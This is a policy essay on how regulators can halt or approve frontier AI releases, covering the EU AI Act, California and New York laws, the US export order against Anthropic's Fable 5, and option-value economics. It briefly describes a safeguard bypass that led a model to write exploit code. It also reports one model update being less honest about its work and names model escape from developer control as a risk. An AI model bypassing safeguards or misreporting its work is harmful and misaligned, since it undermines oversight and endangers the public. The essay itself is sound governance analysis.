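| EU AI Act | The model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" | It has tested the model and reduced the risks | The European Commission | Probably not alone, but it can justify questions and tests |
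| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same | The risk is acceptable by the developer's own criteria | The developer | Yes, if the developer applies the Code strictly |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer releases a frontier model | It has published its safety framework and a report on the model | Nobody | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | Nobody | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | The model passes a classified test of hacking ability | Nothing, though it may offer the government early access | Nobody | No |
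| US export controls | The Commerce Department sees a risk to national security | It has a licence | The Commerce Department | In practice, yes |

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The dangers the developer must address include chemical and biological attacks, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The developer does not need the Commission's permission to release the model.

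These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. An amendment passed in 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A developer can show that it meets Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves and must include a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. Under this readiness criterion, doubt about a capability should count against release. However, the company judges its own model. It sends a report to the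 EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, but doesn't have to wait for an answer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it has not promised under the Code to stop when a risk is unacceptable.

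If the Commission doubts a developer's judgement, it can demand documents (Article 91) and test the model itself or have experts do so (Article 92). Under Article 93 it can then request changes. The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page allows it to ask a developer to:

- comply with the Act's general duties, such as documentation;
- reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it; or
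- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

If a developer refuses the Commission's request, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, and the Commission can make those binding.

Suppose a developer releases a model after failing to rule out that it can break into well-protected systems. The Commission could ask for the test records and run its own tests. If those were also inconclusive, it would struggle to call its concern substantiated, so it probably could not demand safeguards on that ground. The clause on restriction and recall does not use that wording, and the Commission might argue that it can act on less evidence there. The developer would reply that the harshest measure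 can't need less evidence than a milder one, which seems the more natural reading.

The Act also defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm. A danger that nobody has thought of would fall outside that definition. Hacking is a foreseeable danger even when nobody knows how good a particular model is at it, so the Act can still cover a familiar kind of capability whose extent is unknown. A developer can also be fined for testing its model inadequately, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

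The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both already released.

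The Commission may find this power hard to use. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Recalling a leading American model would also have political repercussions. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

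### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessment. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

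The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the final text drops the prohibition. It follows California's approach, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

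Neither law lets an official block a release. Both require disclosure, enforced by fines, and a developer can comply while openly stating that it does not know what its model can do. SB 53 does give some legal force to a company's own rules. If a developer's framework promises to hold a model until certain safeguards are ready and the developer releases it anyway, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. For a company with billions in revenue, the fine matters less than the public finding that it broke its own rules. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, since California can penalise them only for breaking promises they have made.

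### Testing before release

The US and UK governments also test models before release, by agreement with the developers. In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Hatheway doubts that CAISI can be independent of industry when it describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body within government, not a regulator, and it also depends on developers' cooperation.

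A bad result from either does not legally oblige a developer to fix the fault or delay the release. The tests still put some pressure on developers, because a company that ignored a serious warning would find it hard to defend itself after an accident. That pressure is weaker if the public never learns of the warning. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews.

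The White House expanded this voluntary system on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

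An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases". Thirty days is enough for the usual tests of hacking ability but too short for a large laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported in biology. The review also covers only hacking, so a model with an unfamiliar ability in another field would not enter it.

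Officials finished the detailed framework in August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, since a developer could otherwise train its model on them. It is harder to justify hiding the procedure, including who decides and what happens after a bad result.

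### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. The US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

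At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model, in the United States or abroad. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

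The government gave different reasons in different places. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic says officials told it that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Sacks said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks also said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

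Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as narrow, essentially a request for the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for faults like this, no leading developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

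More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

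### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the department's action the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

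The order's legality depends on what a user receives. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives the reply but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this access is probably not a release, because the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain listed countries, but it covered foreign nationals from every country.

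The government's best answer is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, using the model becomes harder to distinguish from receiving it. The law review's response is that people can also reconstruct a program's source code, slowly and imperfectly, from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreigner inside the country does not count as an export.

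Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible for the weights and for some dangerous outputs, but far from clear for all remote use. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

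### The order as a stopping rule

A good stopping rule states its criterion in advance, relies on evidence the affected party can examine, stops no more than necessary and explains how the stop can end. The June order did poorly on all four, though the government can partly defend it on some of them.

Nobody had published a criterion for government intervention. The letter cited the danger of foreign military use, but it did not explain which military uses the models made possible or specify what level of ability or weakness in safeguards would trigger action. Anthropic conceded that the industry had no agreed way to rate a bypass either, which left governments without a standard for when to step in. It has since begun drafting a rating method with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks,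 how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since asking a model to fix some code takes little skill.

Some of the government's evidence may have been intelligence that it could not publish, and publishing a working bypass would have helped attackers. Neither reason explains why it could not give Anthropic a written account in confidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order (S&P Global (2026)).

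Anthropic's evidence was better but not conclusive. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration of an exploit. This shows that Amazon's findings added little risk, but it leaves open whether the same technique could have unlocked Fable 5's stronger abilities on harder targets. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of those abilities, though nobody outside the company could have been sure of that on 12 June. A short suspension while testers checked would have been easier to defend than an open-ended ban.

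The order was also much broader than the fault. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, whose few approved users were defending important software. Anthropic says it had to withdraw a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A narrower order could have required the company to block security work on Fable 5 until it repaired the classifier, which is close to how the dispute ended. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused an earlier request for a repair, the government had more reason to compel one, but that still didn't justify covering every foreign user of both models. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. The government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, so the company had some reason to suspect it was being singled out.

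The letter set no test for ending the suspension. A drug sponsor under a clinical hold gets a list of deficiencies to fix, but Anthropic had to negotiate. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the letter that lifted the controls. In it, Lutnick cited three promises by the company: to look for security risks, to work with the government on release standards and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change", with no criteria, notice, hearing or appeal. The technical fix was also narrow, because a classifier that blocks one technique 99% of the time may do nothing against another.

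One advantage of the order was its speed. The models were offline within five hours and the controls were gone in 18 days, whereas the European procedure could take much longer if the Commission evaluates the model and holds a dialogue first. Speed is valuable if a dangerous ability is already in public use, but it leaves too little time to work out criteria carefully, so they should be written beforehand.

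### From request to permission

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that the government had asked for the limited launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. No law required OpenAI to wait, and the government did not publish a reason for the request or a condition for withdrawing it.

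Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can no longer treat such requests as voluntary. The think tank is a longstanding opponent of the administration, and two cases in one month are little evidence of a system. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. But Kessler's testimony supports the argument. When a congressman asked him what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

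Some members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a law. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). For now, the executive order doesn't require American developers to get permission before releasing a model, but a developer can still lose the right to offer its model to foreigners three days after launch. This can happen even if the model did well in a government test beforehand, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

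## Should AI models need approval before release, as drugs do?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. Under approval regulation, a company could not sell a model, or in some cases even train one, until a regulator had approved it based on experiments showing that it is safe. Approval is a readiness criterion that a government applies, so doubt about what a model can do counts against its release.

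### How an approval scheme would work

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme based mainly on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It covers any model that a company plans to train with more computing power than some large threshold, and it has four stages:

1. *Before training,* the developer describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how its capabilities will progress. The regulator authorises the training run once it has verified the agreed safety and security measures.
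2. *During training,* the regulator lists the requirements for a legal release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. *After training,* the experiments take place and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. *On approval,* the regulator issues a "deployment card", which states how the developer may release the model and which protections it must maintain afterwards.

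Suppose one requirement is that the model gives novices little help in making a known virus. The developer could plan a trial in which some novices use the model and others use only the internet, and agree with the regulator beforehand on the largest acceptable difference between the groups. If the model passes only with its filters on, the card could allow access through the developer's servers but forbid publishing the weights, since anyone with the weights could run the model without the filters.

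The scheme starts before training because a model can cause harm before its release. Thieves can steal the weights, and staff can use the model inside the company without approval. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a regulator that examined only finished models would have acted too late. A drug, by contrast, harms no patient until someone takes it.

Writing the list of requirements during training lets the regulator add to it when a partly trained model shows an unexpected ability. But a developer that has spent heavily on training may then face a requirement that did not exist when it began, so it needs a way to appeal, as drug companies have for clinical holds. It could take disputes about evidence to an independent technical panel and disputes about the regulator's powers to a court. The release should wait for the outcome, at least if the developer wants to publish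 weights, because published weights cannot be recalled if the regulator wins.

### The proposals of 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called in October for an FDA-style approval process, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. Most of the year's other plans would give a regulator less power than the FDA has. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned November document, would station federal examiners inside AI companies but give them no veto.

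| Proposal | Who decides | Time for review | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | The developer, after government tests | Up to a deadline | None |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Up to 30 days | None at first; later, a model must pass before US release |
| Anthropic's draft bill (shared by early November) | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | No fixed period reported | Only for a near-term risk of very large harm |
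| Amodei's outline (November) | The government, after independent tests | Possibly 60 to 90 days before a model may help build its successors | Yes |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November) | Federal agencies set the safeguards and examiners check them | None stated | None stated |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a model. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, liked this design because he thought mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would be less likely to turn into licensing. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a developer could release its model if CAISI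 missed the deadline, so the tests' force would depend on CAISI's staffing. Until 1962, American drug companies could similarly sell a new drug if the regulator did not act in time.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would begin with voluntary tests and make them compulsory once they had proved reliable. He modelled the proposed testing body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral, independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on the new body's board. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that the tests would cover hacking, biological threats and attempts by models to get past their safeguards, with quarterly updates.

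In a reply that thezvi quotes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the voluntary stage. Once passing became compulsory, a dangerous model would stay out of the US market, though its developer could presumably still use it internally.

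The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But the administration has not embraced approval. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI". In September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports.

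Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June for an agency like the FAA with legal power to block unsafe models. The bill his company later drafted is much narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster that would cost over $1 billion or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

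Anthropic's bill is a stopping rule, because the government has to prove its case before it can stop a release. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. An approval scheme would have delayed the model's release until the company resolved the doubt or showed that its safeguards were good enough. Under Anthropic's bill, officials would have had to convince a judge that the danger was foreseeable and near, using evidence that was still unclear to OpenAI. However, requiring a judge's agreement would protect developers from sudden orders like the one against Fable 5.

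On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would be closer to approval than the draft bill is. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline includes risk assessments before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally, outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and the possible waiting period in the table.

The unsigned November framework would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level, much as the Energy Department grades nuclear facilities. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Energy Department can grade a facility largely by how much of each radioactive material it holds, and nobody has an equivalent measure for a model. The embedded examiners are a better idea because they could see internal deployment, which a review just before release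 would miss.

None of these plans is law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would allow the government to block unsafe models. The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants high-risk systems to need federal approval before release. Her plan is also a framework, and she has not introduced it as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

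Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

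### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the harms. These are real difficulties, but some of the differences between drugs and models mean that models need different tests, and a few strengthen the case for approval.

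The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that a one-time certificate doesn't work for a system that keeps changing. An approved pill should stay the same from year to year, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, a shorter time than the 6 to 10 months the FDA takes to decide on a new drug. Drug regulators can handle some change, because manufacturers need approval for major changes to a drug or its production but only have to report minor ones. Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a medical device together with a plan for later modifications.

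An AI regulator could copy this, but could not judge a change by its size. GPT-6.1 Astra was an update, and it was less honest about its work than the model it was meant to replace. The regulator would need to run a standard set of tests on every version and order a full review when the results shifted. Frequent updates therefore change how models must be tested and mean that approval must be renewed, but they don't remove the reason for requiring approval.

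A bigger problem for the comparison with drugs is that AI models have open-ended uses. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use. Nobody could do that for a model that writes legal letters, designs proteins and runs a warehouse. A regulator could judge only whether a model's risk is acceptable and leave customers to judge whether the model is useful. But it would then have to set a limit on risk without weighing the benefits, whereas the FDA can accept harsh side effects in a cancer drug because of the drug's benefits. The regulator could still vary the limit by form of access, allowing vetted security firms to use a model that it would not allow on the open market.

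Drug trials count outcomes such as deaths and strokes, but the AI disasters that worry regulators are too rare to count or have never happened. A regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a model's ability to break into test systems. The FDA similarly relies on surrogate endpoints in accelerated approval, but a later trial can confirm the drug's benefit, whereas no one could run a trial to confirm a catastrophe. This weakens the case for requiring approval, because approval could not provide the assurance that people expect from an approved drug. It doesn't justify letting developers decide alone, since they have the same poor evidence and a financial interest in releasing the model.

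Randomised comparisons can measure some effects of AI models. Researchers can randomly assign novices to work with or without a model, as in the trial with Claude Opus 4. They can also run identical copies of a model thousands of times with and without a safeguard, which no one can do with a patient. Trials can show whether a model helps someone plan an attack. But researchers cannot observe how many attacks would have happened without the model, so its effect on the number of attacks remains a matter of judgement.

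Patients who take a risky drug usually hope to benefit from it and can refuse it, but the victims of a cyberattack never agreed to the attacker's use of a model, and a warning label on the model would not help them. *Certified Safe* argues that developers and users get most of the benefits of AI while the largest risks fall on everyone else, which is a standard economic reason for regulation. This makes the case for approval stronger than it is for many drugs. It also means that testers should imitate a determined attacker rather than a typical customer.

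The case for approval before release also depends on how easily a product can be recalled. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. A hosted model is easier to recall than a bottle of medicine, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5 within hours. Published weights cannot be recalled, so advance approval is most valuable for them. For some hosted models, giving a regulator the power to suspend them quickly and fairly might work nearly as well as advance approval.

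### Objections to approval

Approval takes time, and delay has its own harms, such as software flaws that a better model would have helped people fix sooner. The length of the delay depends on how much work the regulator has. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a model every two months and each review took 30 days, the regulator would handle 30 reviews a year, with two or three under way at once. That is a far smaller load than the FDA's.

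A fixed review period also delays each release without necessarily reducing the number of releases, because the developer can work on its next model while it waits. Amodei's possible waiting period is deliberately different. If a 90-day wait had begun when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model could not have helped to build GPT-6.2 Astra.

Small firms might be unable to afford an application, but most proposals exempt them. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework covered only developers that build very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier, as measured by capability benchmarks. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* describes this exemption as an answer to the charge that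 large companies want regulation to hold back smaller rivals.

An exemption based on money is less safe than one based on capability, because it would let through a small company that cheaply retrained someone else's model to be dangerous. A rule based on capability could cover that model, but only if somebody tested it first. A short, free screening test would cost a small firm little, and the regulator could reserve the full review for models that scored high on it.

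Large companies could still capture the regulator. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into private companies, so a regulator would have to hire from the firms it oversees or depend on them for expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares evaluators paid by AI companies to credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because they took fees from the firms whose securities they rated.

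Industry can fund oversight without gaining influence over it. Drug companies pay fees that fund FDA reviews, but they can't choose their reviewer. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, has a weaker safeguard against industry influence. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says each very large developer would hire its own verifier, although the government would license and oversee the verifiers. Unless the government assigned verifiers, a developer could choose the most lenient one. Under the proposal in the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies could pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards.

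Politicians could also misuse the power. After the Fable 5 order, developers have reason to fear that an approval agency would give officials more chances to favour one company over another. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, offers a partial remedy from export control. For decades, the government published the thresholds at which encryption and computer hardware needed a licence but kept its assessment methods secret. AI developers could likewise know in advance which abilities would trigger a review and how long it could last.

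Foreign developers are harder to regulate. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that Hassabis offers them only one reason to submit their models, which is access to the US market. That is a strong reason for hosted services, and it is also why foreign drug companies apply to the FDA. Australia plans to use access to its own market in the same way. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government intends to make independent evaluation and other protections mandatory for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. Such rules do far less about weights published abroad, because a government can forbid local companies to sell services based on them but can't stop people from downloading copies.

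The hardest objection to requiring approval is that there are no settled tests for the most serious dangers. Defenders of approval can reply that drug approval also began with limited science. Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938, after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, and did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. A legal requirement also gives companies a reason to pay for better tests. However, a toxicity test could have shown that the elixir was poisonous before anyone took it. The company's laboratory had checked only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. No existing test reliably reveals whether an AI model has hidden goals, so a regulator can't require one.

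Requiring approval would help most where a sound test exists but a developer might skip it or ignore the result, which is more often true of hacking than of hidden misalignment. Where the tests are poor, a regulator could still demand a safety case and approve the model only for limited access and a limited time. *Certified Safe* calls for urgent work on better evaluations and a specific list of release conditions, starting well before any approval law takes effect. Without them, a regulator would have to refuse nearly every advanced model or approve models on evidence it had no good way to judge.

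## Can ignorance of a model's limits justify holding it back?

The best case for holding back a poorly understood model is that release may be irreversible, while delay can usually be reversed and can give testers time to find out whether the model is dangerous. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can take them back. If it keeps a harmless model for three months too long, users lose three months of benefits, but the developer can still release it.

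### Option value

Economists developed this argument for decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) found that waiting can be right even if building looks worthwhile on average and waiting has a cost. This requires that the benefits be uncertain, the decision be irreversible, and people be able to learn more before they decide. The OECD calls the value of the information gained from such a delay "quasi-option value".

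Suppose that publishing a model's weights does 10 units of good if the model is safe and 30 units of harm if it is dangerous, and that the chance it is dangerous is 20%.

- *Publish now:* 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- *Wait, test, and publish only if the model is safe:* 0.8 × 10 = 8, less 1 for the delay, which leaves 7.
- *Wait without learning anything, then publish:* 2 − 1 = 1.

Publishing now has an expected value of 2, so a developer that only added up costs and benefits would publish. Waiting and testing has an expected value of 7. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two quantities that people often confuse. The value of learning, once the developer has decided to wait, is 7 − 1 = 6, where 1 is the value of waiting without learning. The net value of waiting rather than publishing is 7 − 2 = 5, and the developer should base its decision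 on this second quantity.

Delaying a model's release is worse than releasing it if the developer learns nothing about the model in the meantime. The argument for delay also weakens if the developer can withdraw the model quickly after release, or if the delay itself causes irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient the model might have helped.

Economists disagree about how far the result extends to choices of degree, such as how many people should get access. Epstein argued in 1980 that the prospect of learning does not always call for a more cautious first step. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the genuine exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice. The dispute hardly affects the decision to publish a model's weights, which is a yes-or-no choice.

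A more serious difficulty is that some harms may appear only when people use the product. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that might prove harmful after some industries can no longer give it up. In the model, society grows more confident as time passes without a disaster, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, a faster-improving technology should often spread more slowly. But the model assumes, mostly for simplicity, that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

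*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. Suppose a model brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. With no prospect of learning, releasing it is worthwhile only if the chance $\mu$ that it is harmful is below 25%. If one period of full use would reveal any harm and the developer could then withdraw the model, the expected value of release is $1 - 4\mu$ in the first period and $1 - \mu$ in the second. The total is positive if $\mu$ is below 40%, so the chance to learn from use makes a riskier release worthwhile.

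The table gives the effect of learning on the first release in Gans's model, compared with a case in which nobody can learn anything.

| How people discover the harm | If release is reversible | If release is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Release more widely | Release less widely if the model looks beneficial so far; perhaps try it on a small scale if it looks harmful |
| In the laboratory | No change | Release less widely if the model looks beneficial so far; no change if it looks harmful |

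Testers can at least partly investigate a model's hacking ability in a laboratory, but they can't learn there how the model will affect the way a generation of students learns to write. A developer therefore has a much better case for holding a model back over uncertainty about its hacking ability than over uncertainty about its effect on students' writing.

Developers can sometimes learn from a model's use in a small trial before committing to a full release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, finds that greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, but can also make a pilot more valuable if its possible losses are limited. Giving a model only to vetted partners limits those losses if the worry is misuse by strangers, but not if the worry is that the model might escape its developer's control.

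### A worked case

The value of a hold, compared with releasing the model at once, is roughly

$$V = p\,s\,L - m\,b - (1-p)\,f\,W,$$

where

- $p$ is the chance that the model has a dangerous capability;
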